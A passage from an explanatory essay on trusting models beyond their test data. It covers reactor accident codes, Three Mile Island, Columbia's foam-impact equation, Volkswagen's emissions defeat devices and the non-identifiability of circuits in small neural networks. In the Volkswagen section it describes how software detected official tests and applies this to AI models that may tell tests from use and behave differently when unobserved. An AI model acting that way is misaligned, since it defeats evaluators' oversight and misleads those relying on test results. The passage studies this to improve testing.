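| Level that 95% of samples stay below | 1,447 | 1,399 | 1,336 |
| Biases added separately | 110 | 84 | 236 |
| Final 95% value | 1,557 | 1,483 | 1,572 |

The final figure for the accident was 1,572 °F, 628 °F below the limit. The second reflood peak had looked like the mildest part of the accident until the team added the biases, which made it the worst.

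### From a small vessel to a full-size one

None of the whole-accident experiments took place in a full-size plant. In the earlier formula for changed conditions, the test distribution μ and the accident distribution ν therefore have no queries in common, so TV(μ, ν) is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Applying results from the small facilities to the reactor needs an argument from physics, because statistics alone can't justify it.

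The NRC's guide divides the equations in a code into models, which follow from fundamental physical laws, and correlations, which contain constants fitted to measurements and predict some details of a process over a limited range of conditions. A correlation fitted to steam in a narrow pipe may fail in a wide one, even though mass, energy and momentum obey the same laws in both. The guide therefore advises against using correlations beyond the range in which they were developed or tested. Companies that extrapolate a model must estimate the added uncertainty with the help of physical laws. For one family of correlations, Appendix K requires the program itself to check that conditions are still within the stated range.

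For example, emergency water enters near the top of a ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core, and has to fall to the bottom while steam rushes up the gap towards the break. The steam carries some of the water out. Engineers had measured how much reached the bottom in model vessels at one fifteenth, two fifteenths and one fifth of full size, and then in a full-size German vessel that used injected steam in place of a nuclear core. TRAC predicted too much water reaching the bottom at the small scales and too little at full size.

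The code was too pessimistic about a real plant, but an analyst with data from only the small vessels would have concluded that it was too optimistic. In the full-size vessel, much of the water could fall on the side away from the break while the steam rose near it. The narrow gaps of the small models largely suppressed this pattern. The CSAU team subtracted 34 °F from the reflood temperatures to allow for the difference.

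Knowing the mechanism was useful here even though it didn't give the right answer in advance. It let engineers pick out one process, see that its behaviour might depend on size, and build a full-size test of it without endangering anyone. They could not have done this with a code that only matched inputs to final temperatures. They still had to trust the equations that join the parts, which they could check only in small facilities, mostly with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Boyack and colleagues treat good results from such facilities as supporting evidence but say the results don't transfer directly to a full-size plant.

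### Fifty-nine runs

Many later analyses replace CSAU's fitted formulas with a simpler method, based on a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. The analyst runs the code 59 times, each time with new random values for all the uncertain inputs, and takes the highest temperature from these runs as the safety figure.

To see why 59 is enough, let T be the temperature that 95% of all such runs would stay below. Each run has a 0.95 chance of landing below T, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. The chance that at least one run lands above T is therefore

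1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.9515

If any run is above T, the hottest run is above T. The analyst can say with 95% confidence that the hottest of the 59 runs is at least as hot as 95% of all possible runs. With 58 runs, the confidence would be 94.9%. This is the same calculation as the zero-failure bound for the document assistant, with 59 clean tests and a failure rate of 5%.

The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of inputs, which makes the method attractive for a slow code. Trying every combination of three values for each of seven inputs would take 2,187 runs, and with 40 inputs it would take more than ten billion billion. But the hottest of 59 runs can vary a good deal from one set to the next. An analyst who has time for 93 runs may use the second-hottest, which gives the same guarantee and usually varies less.

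But T describes the code's outputs under the analyst's assumed ranges, not the temperature in a reactor. If a faulty equation makes every run too cool, all 59 share the error. In the CSAU demonstration, for example, the code applied one heat-transfer correlation in a way that misrepresented the effects of scale. The team allowed 160 °F for this at the second reflood peak, and another 106 °F for the code's poor treatment of steam binding. Extra runs would not have revealed either problem, so someone had to examine the equations and know what they left out.

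The ranges are open to question too. *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU* (2011), which discusses rival methods, points out that a plant description can contain up to about 100,000 inputs, of which analysts vary a few dozen. They must rely on the experts' ranking to justify leaving the rest unchanged.

### Three Mile Island

The most serious accident at a US commercial reactor began with a small leak. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but the valve then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed.

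Emergency pumps started automatically and could have kept the core covered. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. The level was high, and they took this to mean that the system was too full, although steam was forming elsewhere in it and water was moving towards the open valve. They cut the flow from the pumps, and about half the core melted.

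The rule had always covered a range of break sizes, but analysts concentrated on large breaks because these gave the highest calculated temperatures. It seemed reasonable that a plant able to survive the worst case could survive lesser ones, and for the equipment this was roughly true. But automatic systems have to handle a large break because it is over so quickly, while a small break can last for hours, giving operators time to help or do harm. The presidential commission on the accident criticised the preoccupation with large breaks for this reason. The plant's operators had been trained to worry about overfilling the system, and nobody had prepared them for a leak that made the water level appear to rise.

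Small breaks also differ physically from large ones. According to the NRC's guide, steam and water have time to separate in a small break, so the location of the remaining water matters as well as its amount. For these accidents, the NRC ranks errors in the calculation as much less important than whether operators recognise the event and whether the equipment is available and correctly used. A perfect code for large breaks, run with the emergency pumps on, would not have predicted the accident at Three Mile Island.

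After the accident, the NRC's action plan called on the industry to make its small-break calculations more realistic. Operators need to know what their instruments will show, so deliberately pessimistic assumptions are a poor basis for their instructions. *Uncertainty analysis of minimum vessel liquid inventory during a small-break LOCA* later adapted CSAU to a small break in a reactor by Babcock & Wilcox, which also supplied Three Mile Island. The main quantity became the least water that would remain in the vessel, instead of peak temperature.

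### Reasons for trust, and a dissent

The NRC doesn't rely on a company's code alone. Its staff have their own codes, and the 1988 Federal Register notice, citing twenty years' experience, describes independent analysis by independent methods as the most effective way to review a company's work. Large breaks are also very unlikely, and the 5% left outside the safety figure applies only if one happens. The NRC judged that the choice between a realistic code and Appendix K had little effect on the risk to the public. The guide's main justification for the 95% level is that engineers already used it for similar questions.

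Perhaps the best reason to trust these codes is the margin between the calculated temperature and the limit. In the CSAU demonstration, an undiscovered error would have had to exceed 628 °F to put the temperature over the limit, more than twice the total of the biases the team had found at the second reflood peak. But companies wanted realistic codes partly to use some of that margin, and Boyack and colleagues list higher power and longer fuel cycles among the possible benefits. The guide calls for more care with the statistics as the calculated temperature approaches 2,200 °F, which is sensible, though better statistics would not reveal a physical process missing from the code.

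The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) Methodology for Determination of Uncertainty* (1989), a letter to the NRC's chairman, endorsed CSAU as a guide for reviewers and a model for companies. One member, Harold Lewis, added that his colleagues had been too charitable. Varying the inputs shows how sensitive the code is to them, he wrote, but "sensitivity is not uncertainty" unless someone already knows how uncertain the inputs are. Comparing the code with experiments might reveal its real error, but developers use those same experiments to improve the code, so its error in other circumstances remains unknown. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they measure a model's accuracy on the data they used to train it.

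Lewis wanted to know the chance that, in a real accident, the cladding would be 100 °F hotter than the code predicted. CSAU does not directly give that probability. Its own figures partly support him, since the biases raised the overall 95% value by 125 °F, from 1,447 to 1,572 °F, a change the sampling had missed. But he was too dismissive, because the team found those errors by comparing the code's equations with the physics and with tests at several scales, which is as much a part of CSAU as the sampling is.

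### Current guidance

Both options remain in the regulations, and the 1989 guide still describes the realistic one. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2013) found that the guide was still in its original version and lacked newer data. Regulatory Guide 1.203, which the NRC announced in the Federal Register (2006) with a matching chapter for its own reviewers, gives broader advice on developing and testing accident codes. According to the NRC, the reviewers check that a company has either estimated the uncertainty of a realistic calculation or shown that its result is conservative. Companies must report errors in their codes at least once a year, and within 30 days if the errors change the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F. They must add the sizes of errors in opposite directions rather than let them cancel, because two large mistakes that balance are still a reason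 to doubt the code.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would let companies make some changes to their accident calculations before the NRC has reviewed them. These changes now need the NRC's approval first. To qualify, a company would need an acceptable programme for testing its simulations and measuring their uncertainty. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026), much the same case that the NRC made in 1988. The NRC listed 23 November 2026 as the last planned date for the rule. It was not yet final in late October, when a narrower rule on reusing evidence from government demonstration reactors became the first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential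 order (Hale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026).

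## The Columbia foam strike: a model used outside its test data

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers found the strike on film the next day. While the shuttle was in orbit, they estimated the damage with a fitted equation called Crater. The result was alarming, but they found reasons to discount it. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the engineers' reasoning.

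Two materials protected the wing from the heat of re-entry. Light, brittle tiles covered the underside, and panels of a tougher material called reinforced carbon-carbon formed the leading edge. A hole in either could let superheated air reach the aluminium structure inside and melt it.

### An equation for small debris

Engineers on the Apollo programme wrote the original equation in 1966 to estimate the pits that tiny meteoroids make in a spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985 others adapted it to debris hitting the shuttle's tiles. NASA and its contractors mostly used it on launch days, to judge whether ice falling from the tank was a threat. The equation is

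p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole; L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the piece of foam; and V is its speed perpendicular to the tile. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments, so Crater resembles the correlations in a reactor code, which engineers should trust only within the range they have tested.

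That range was narrow, because the experimenters used pieces of at most 3 cubic inches and fired them at single tiles rather than at groups of tiles fitted together as on the shuttle. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed larger debris could hit the shuttle. In these tests Crater predicted deeper holes than the debris made, and engineers came to call it conservative.

| | Crater's tested or applicable range | Columbia's foam, as analysed |
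|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The Board's best estimate is that the foam block measured 20 by 10 by 6 inches. That is 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test piece, which was 3 cubic inches. During the flight, the engineers thought the ratio might be 640, because their larger estimate of the block was 20 by 16 by 6 inches.

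Checking Crater's inputs one at a time would have made the problem look much smaller. Shape, density and speed were all within their limits, and the diameter was only three times too large. For a given shape and V*, the hole's depth in the equation grows in proportion to the foam's width. No test had shown whether this held for a piece hundreds of times larger in volume than the test pieces.

### Two warnings and two explanations

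The Boeing analyst who ran Crater had formal training but had used the program only twice. The analyst had reservations about using it for this strike but didn't consult Boeing's more experienced team in California, which had just handed over responsibility for the work. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath.

The engineers assessing the strike gave two reasons for not believing this. Crater had overstated the damage in tests with small pieces, and its equation leaves out the denser, much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam would have stopped at this layer. The Board found that they had no theoretical or experimental evidence for this conclusion.

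Later calculations assumed that the damage stopped at the dense layer. On 26 January Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team, reported on a possible gouge 30 inches long that reached down to that layer. Boeing's heat and stress calculations predicted that the wing would not burn through if such a gouge were near the landing gear. Even careful calculations based on that assumption could not show whether the foam had gone deeper.

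For the leading edge, the analysts used a similar equation based on tests from 1984. Engineers had fired ice cylinders, 3.75 inches long and 0.875 inches across, at carbon panels to help designers choose how thick to make the panels. The equation predicted that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. A separate study of the foam's possible paths included one that hit the leading edge at 21 degrees.

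So this equation's result was also a warning. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged, without a calculation, that it would not penetrate the panels at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

The team knew it had too little evidence and wanted the Department of Defense to photograph the wing. Managers would not request the photographs unless the engineers could show a "mandatory need", so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger before they could get the photographs that might show it. Buhl and colleagues' rule for AI safety cases would have put the burden of proof on the managers.

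On 24 January the team presented its results. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. An hour later a manager who had heard the presentation summarised it for the managers in charge of the mission. He mentioned a lot of uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact but said that the analysis did not show a potential for burn-through, and nobody at the meeting asked a technical question.

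### Firing foam at a wing

After the accident, sensor data and recovered debris pointed to a hole in the eighth panel of the left wing's leading edge. Many at NASA still doubted that foam could break such a panel, so the Board had Southwest Research Institute fire foam at real panels with a compressed-gas gun.

The first carbon panel, from the shuttle Discovery, developed a crack 5.5 inches long. The crack alone would probably not have let in enough hot air to cause serious harm. On 7 July 2003 the engineers fired a 1.67-pound (0.76 kg) block at 777 feet per second (237 m/s) at panel 8 from Atlantis, which had flown 26 missions. It made a hole about 16 by 17 inches. Warwick wrote in FlightGlobal that the damage surprised the testers.

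The block struck at 25.1 degrees, compared with 21 degrees in the flight analysis. Three degrees were added to allow for the spin of the real foam. The engineers also aimed at a point where they expected high stresses. The test therefore showed that such a strike could break a panel, but not that it always would. The Board concluded from the test, the sensor data and the debris that the foam had caused the accident.

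The investigators also built a physical model of foam hitting tile, which James Walker of Southwest Research Institute describes in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003). Walker measured the pressure at which each material starts to crush, about 32 pounds per square inch for the foam and 50 for the tile. From these figures and the materials' densities and stiffness, Walker calculated that foam begins to crush a tile when

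V sin θ > 224 feet per second

where V is now the foam's full speed and θ is the angle at which it meets the surface. At 723 feet per second, the angle has to exceed 18 degrees. The size of the foam does not appear in the formula, which gave a physical reason to expect that results from one-inch cubes would apply to large blocks.

Five foam shots at a tile-covered landing-gear door agreed with the formula. The foam hit at angles of 5 to 13 degrees and only gouged the edges of some tiles. But all five shots were below the formula's threshold, so they did not test whether large blocks start to cause damage there.

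Walker's model could not replace the tests on the leading edge. It calculated the stresses in a carbon panel, but researchers lacked the data to predict when the material would break, so Walker had to estimate the breaking stress from the two panels the engineers had already fired at.

### What went wrong in the analysis

The engineers used both equations far outside the tested conditions. This was defensible in itself, because Crater was quick, while detailed computer simulations of the impact needed time-consuming comparison with experiments before anyone could rely on them. A rough answer from Crater could have justified examining the wing more closely.

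The engineers also had no estimate of Crater's error for such a large piece. Calling the model "conservative" obscured this, because the word described the direction of its error in small tests, and they assumed the direction would stay the same. The Board says Crater's precision outside its validated limits is unknown. Because the test and flight conditions did not overlap, the earlier bound for changed conditions does not limit the error. Investigators needed more than five months to get direct evidence from a full-size test on the eighth panel. Photographs were the best evidence available during the 16-day flight.

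The most instructive mistake was using untested physical explanations to dismiss a warning. Tiles do have a strong lower layer, and foam is much less dense than ice, but the engineers had not shown that either fact was enough to offset the size of the foam.

For the leading edge, the analysts had compared the densities of the foam and the ice but left out the difference in size. A cylinder of solid ice the size of those in the 1984 tests weighs about 34 grams, while the foam weighed about 760 grams, over 20 times as much. According to Walker's analysis, the load on a panel depends on the pressure of the impact and the area it acts on, so a large block of foam can put a heavy load on a panel even though the material is soft and light.

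The engineers were probably right about the tiles. The foam would have hit most of the underside at only about five degrees, and the shots at the landing-gear door suggest that this would have done little harm. But in Walker's model, this is because the foam would have been moving too slowly into the surface, not because the dense layer would have stopped it. The engineers had used much the same argument to reach a false conclusion about the panels, so a reviewer could not have told from the arguments alone which conclusion to believe.

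Knowledge of a mechanism can justify going beyond the test data, but the reactor engineers who relied on such knowledge also ran a full-size test. An AI developer with a plausible reason to ignore a probe's alarm is in the same position as the Columbia team. The reason may be correct, but it needs its own evidence, especially if it makes the system look safer.

### NASA's standard for models

The Board recommended that NASA replace Crater with validated, physics-based models. NASA's first attempts had problems. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues) quotes a 2005 review which found that NASA had spent tens of millions of dollars on linked models without clear objectives or a good understanding of the models' limitations. The reviewers warned that "experience and instinct are poor substitutes for careful analysis of uncertainty".

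NASA had by then started work on a general standard for models, with Crater as a motivating example. It issued the standard, NASA-STD-7009, in an interim version in 2006 and a permanent one in 2008. The current version, revision B, is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which was approved on 5 March 2024. NASA (2026) has prepared a handbook on how to comply with it.

The standard has 43 requirements. Modellers must record a model's purpose, its assumptions, the uses NASA permits and the range of inputs for which its results agree well with reality. They must also give certain information to anyone who makes decisions based on the results. Much of this information was missing or hard to find in January 2003.

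| What modellers must now report | What happened with Columbia |
|---|---|
| A warning on any result from outside the validated range, with the limit exceeded, the extent and the likely effect on the result | The difference in size was in the last line of a slide whose title stressed conservatism |
| The uncertainty in numbers or words, or a clear statement that no estimate exists | The team stressed that much was uncertain, but managers received no numerical range |
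| Any violated assumptions and their likely effect | Nobody presented the assumptions in full to the mission's managers |
| The analysts' training and experience | The analyst had used Crater only twice before |
| The risks of relying on the result and the reasons for accepting them | Managers heard that there was no safety issue, with little discussion of why |

The standard does not forbid extrapolation and sets no minimum credibility for models. Blattnig and colleagues explain that because the standard had to cover every kind of model NASA uses, it could not prescribe technical methods and concentrates on what decision makers need to know. Individual programmes decide whether to require the standard and can adjust its requirements with approval. It recommends, but does not require, that modellers report dissenting technical opinions.

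These rules would have made it harder for managers to overlook how far outside its test data Crater was being used. The standard accepts an entry stating that no uncertainty estimate exists, which would have been the accurate entry for Crater. Managers still would not have known whether the foam had broken the wing, and they would still have had to decide whether to ask for the photographs.

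## Volkswagen diesels: behaviour that changed outside the test

From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. Software in the engine's computer detected the conditions of an official test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Unlike Columbia's engineers, who had no test results for a piece of foam as large as the one that hit the wing, regulators had plenty of test results, but all of them came from conditions in which the pollution controls were fully running.

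### The laboratory test

For an emissions test, a technician fixes the car to a chassis dynamometer, whose rollers let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a set speed profile while instruments measure the exhaust. The American city test, called FTP-75, takes 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km, with frequent stops and an average speed of 34 km/h. Its designers based it on a real route through Los Angeles, and regulators used the result as a surrogate for the car's emissions on ordinary roads. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* (2017) that the conditions are standardised and public so that an independent laboratory can test every car fairly. Manufacturers therefore also know exactly what a test looks like.

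Manufacturers had reasons to use that knowledge. NOx contributes to smog and is linked to asthma, but every way of reducing it in diesel exhaust has a drawback. Feeding exhaust back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the car's soot filter. One kind of catalyst traps NOx but needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clean it. Another system injects a urea solution that the owner has to refill. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000.

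One part of Volkswagen's software checked whether the car might be in a test, and another changed the engine's settings if it was not. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulators' notice to the company, which lists the steering wheel's position, speed, running time and air pressure among the inputs. The engine stayed in its clean mode until the readings ruled out a test. Running clean on an ordinary drive by mistake did the company little harm, so the check could be imprecise as long as it almost never mistook a test for an ordinary drive. General Motors had used a much cruder check in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off, and switching it on changed the fuel mixture and raised carbon monoxide above the limit.

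### Three cars in California

European researchers had already found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit of NOx on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, hired West Virginia University to take similar measurements in the United States. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for three cars. Cars A and B were Volkswagens with the same engine but different NOx controls, and car C was a larger car from another manufacturer.

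The researchers drove the cars over five routes, usually twice each, with portable instruments on board. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested cars A and B in its own laboratory, so the researchers could also check the portable instruments against laboratory equipment. The limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

| Average NOx (g/km) | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
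| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

The Los Angeles city route is the most informative comparison, because it largely follows the streets on which the FTP-75 laboratory test is based. Vehicle A emitted 45 times as much NOx there as in the laboratory, and Vehicle B about 50 times as much. Traffic was slower than in the test and the instruments made the cars heavier, which could have raised emissions, but the road runs began with a warm engine, which normally lowers them.

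Hard driving did not explain the gap either. In a laboratory test with fast acceleration and speeds up to 129 km/h, Vehicle B stayed about 97% below the limit. It had therefore passed both gentle and aggressive driving on the rollers, and it failed both in the city and in the hills. Vehicle C exceeded the limit by a wide margin only in the hills, which showed that a diesel could stay close to the limit in city traffic. (Its Los Angeles city run fell on a public holiday with unusually light traffic, but it did well in San Francisco too.)

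The researchers also drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 km, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its NOx emissions averaged six times the limit but were below it on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 km/h. Road tests only on such stretches would not have revealed the excess emissions.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They had found no fault codes in the cars, and they took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that A and B "were operating as intended and did not have any malfunctions". The cars were working as designed, but the design included software that weakened the emissions controls outside the test.

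### The regulators' findings

CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated and demanded an explanation. A letter from CARB (2015) dates Volkswagen's admission to 3 September 2015. On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation, which CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* summarises. The EPA accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device" in about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines. In US law this is, with some exceptions, a device that weakens a car's pollution controls in conditions drivers can expect to meet in normal use.

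A week later the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such devices. CARB screened two models with 3.0-litre engines, an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, using more than the standard test cycles. On 2 November the EPA issued a second notice, for 3.0-litre cars that emitted up to nine times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a final total of about 590,000 vehicles.

### Why more laboratory tests would not have helped

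Let T be the set of queries that look like tests to the system. An honest car is clean on every query, while a switching car is clean on the queries in T and dirty on the rest. If regulators take all their tests from T, both cars give the same results, so

P(results | switching car) / P(results | honest car) = 1

By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Because the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same however many tests the regulators run.

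Suppose a regulator believes that 90% of car models meet the emissions limit both in the laboratory and on the road, 5% change their behaviour to meet it only during the test, and 5% never meet it. When a model passes the laboratory test, the regulator can rule out the last possibility. The chance that the model also meets the limit on the road rises to 94.7%, but the chance that it meets the limit only during the test also rises slightly, to 5.3%. The test is useful because it catches cars that can't meet the limit at all, but it doesn't help the regulator tell the other two kinds apart.

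In Srivastava's self-driving car example, a large enough trial would eventually include snow. But tests drawn only from T never include a query outside it, however many are run. If 1% of tests fell outside T, about 300 tests would give a 95% chance of including at least one. A few tests outside T are therefore more useful for detecting behaviour that changes there than any number within it.

Some AI models may be able to tell tests from use. A system with this ability can also cause the worst case in the earlier bound for changed conditions, because its behaviour changes in exactly the conditions that the tests don't cover.

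Whether a query belongs to T depends on what the system can detect, not on what the testers intend. An unannounced laboratory test that follows the standard cycle is still in T. To learn how the system behaves in use, testers have to give it queries it can't distinguish from use, or examine how it works inside.

### Road measurements and firmware

Road measurements from a few drives disproved the claim that the two Volkswagens stayed within the limit in normal driving. The researchers didn't need to know anything about the software.

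But the measurements did not show the cause. Thompson and colleagues suggested several innocent reasons why Vehicle B might emit more than Vehicle C, including a catalyst that was too small and a setting meant to make the urea last longer. They also limited their conclusions to the three cars they had driven. Regulators learned the real cause when Volkswagen admitted it.

Contag and colleagues studied the firmware, the program stored in the engine's computer. They built a tool that searches the program, without running it, for code that compares a drive with the speed profiles of official tests. The tool successfully analysed 924 versions of Volkswagen's firmware, taking less than two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, spread over eight years and more than a dozen models. In 247 versions, the researchers confirmed that the result of this comparison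 changed the settings for feeding exhaust back into the engine.

This evidence could reveal a switch in models that nobody had tested on the road, and a small catalyst could not account for it. However, it did not measure how much NOx a car emitted. In 73 of the 406 versions, for instance, the manufacturer had disabled all the test profiles that the tool found. The researchers also knew what to look for, since Volkswagen had already confessed and car enthusiasts were trading the software's technical documentation online.

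Contag and colleagues found no trace of Volkswagen's method when they examined the firmware of a Fiat 500X. Further manual analysis showed that the car cleaned its NOx catalyst less often once the engine had run for about as long as a standard test. They call this a defeat device. Fiat Chrysler had denied in 2016 that its diesels could detect a laboratory test or ran their controls only during one, but a timer does not need to detect a test. The researchers acknowledge that their tool covers such methods poorly, so finding nothing with it would not have shown that a car's emissions were low on the road.

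The road measurements were the stronger evidence for a reviewer deciding whether to approve a car, because they tested the claim that mattered. The firmware was more useful for explaining the failure and determining its extent. Neither could have proved that a car would be clean on every drive.

Investigators can also learn about a mechanism from outside. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) gives a seven-step method for finding suspicious engine settings by testing the vehicle, without access to its code. An investigator can change something that should not affect the engine, such as the position of the steering wheel, and see whether emissions change. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense. If emissions do change, the investigator has evidence of a switch in the program.

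### Europe's road test

The European Commission had started work on better tests before the scandal. According to Thompson and colleagues, the two options its experts favoured were a laboratory test with a randomly generated speed profile and a road test with portable instruments. An ICCT study (2014) combined road data on 15 diesel cars, and nearly all the suppliers of its European data were taking part in the Commission's work.

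After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. On average they emitted more than six times the limit. Many of the manufacturers openly admitted reducing emission controls in some conditions and claimed a legal exemption, such as the one for protecting the engine.

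The EU chose the road test, and since September 2017 new car models have had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through city, country and motorway traffic as well as the laboratory test. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road. For new models from 2020, the allowance fell to 1.43 times the limit, and the extra 43% was meant to cover the uncertainty of portable instruments.

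These rules narrowed the gap but did not close it. They allow more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, and they limit the temperature, altitude and driving style of a valid test drive. A car that cut its emissions controls outside those limits could still pass, although the separate ban on defeat devices would apply. A manufacturer could also try to program a car to recognise the road test, but that is harder when the route and traffic vary.

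Varied tests are also harder to repeat. Vehicle A emitted 0.41 g/km on one run of the highway route and 0.81 on another, when it was in rush-hour traffic and its soot filter was cleaning itself. A regulator comparing two cars close to the limit would still want a laboratory test. Both kinds of test are useful, provided nobody treats the laboratory result as a measurement of ordinary driving.

### A switch that people built

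Volkswagen's switch was deliberate. According to the US Department of Justice, those responsible realised they could not build a diesel engine that both met the stricter NOx standards and sold well in the United States, so they decided to cheat the tests with software. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in January 2017 and, in its plea agreement, accepted a statement of facts describing its conduct.

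The case therefore gives no evidence about how often training would unintentionally produce such a switch in a neural network. The argument about test results applies whether or not anyone intended the switch, but an unintended one would be harder to investigate. Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had built and could eventually explain it to the regulators. If a switch arose in training, there might be nobody who could explain it and no documentation to show investigators where to look.

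## Small neural networks that fit several explanations

The researchers who searched Volkswagen's firmware were looking for code that engineers had written. A neural network has no such code, only numbers set by training. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have found thousands of incompatible explanations that pass the usual tests, even though researchers have full access to these numbers. The right explanation is then not identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not single it out.

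### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example simple enough to check by hand. A network's input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Y therefore always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce Y. This is called overdetermination, when an effect has several causes, each sufficient by itself.

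An explanation here is a circuit, the part of the network that supposedly does the work. The four candidates are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit ∅. To find out what a circuit predicts, researchers set every node outside it to 0. With only A in the circuit, B is 0 and Y = A = X. With only B, the result is the same, and with both nodes nothing changes. The empty circuit always gives 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. If X is 1 with probability p, the errors on ordinary queries, which ask only for the output on a given input, are

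L({A}) = L({B}) = L({A, B}) = 0 and L(∅) = p

More data would not help, because three of the explanations are already right about both possible inputs.

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. Here that would rule out {A, B}, the only circuit that includes both working pathways, and leave {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike must give {A} and {B} the same score.

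Interventions distinguish the candidates. For example, when X is 0, setting A to 1 changes the network's output to 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it omits A. The table gives the output for each query, where "X" means that the output equals the input.

| Query | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X | 0 |
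| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the five queries are equally common, {A} and {B} are each wrong 20% of the time, whatever the value of p. {A, B} is never wrong.

Adding queries can only shrink the set of exact explanations. Let Z(Q) be the explanations that answer every query in a set Q correctly. If a larger set Q′ contains all of Q, any explanation that is right about all of Q′ is also right about all of Q, so

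Z(Q′) ⊆ Z(Q)

If explanations must be exact, new queries can remove them from the list but never add one. But if every candidate makes some mistakes, new queries can change which one is best.

{A} is therefore a perfect surrogate on ordinary queries, and no number of them would reveal that it leaves out half of the mechanism. A surrogate differs from a mechanism only in its answers to further queries, usually interventions. Claiming to have found the mechanism means claiming to be right about a larger set of queries, much as Woodward's deeper explanations hold over a wider range of changes. Even {A, B} has outperformed only three other explanations, on interventions that set one node at a time.

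The difference matters to anyone who acts on the explanation. If a developer accepted the explanation {A} and disabled node A to stop the network from giving 1, the network would still give 1 through B. In language models, too, other components sometimes compensate for a disabled one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

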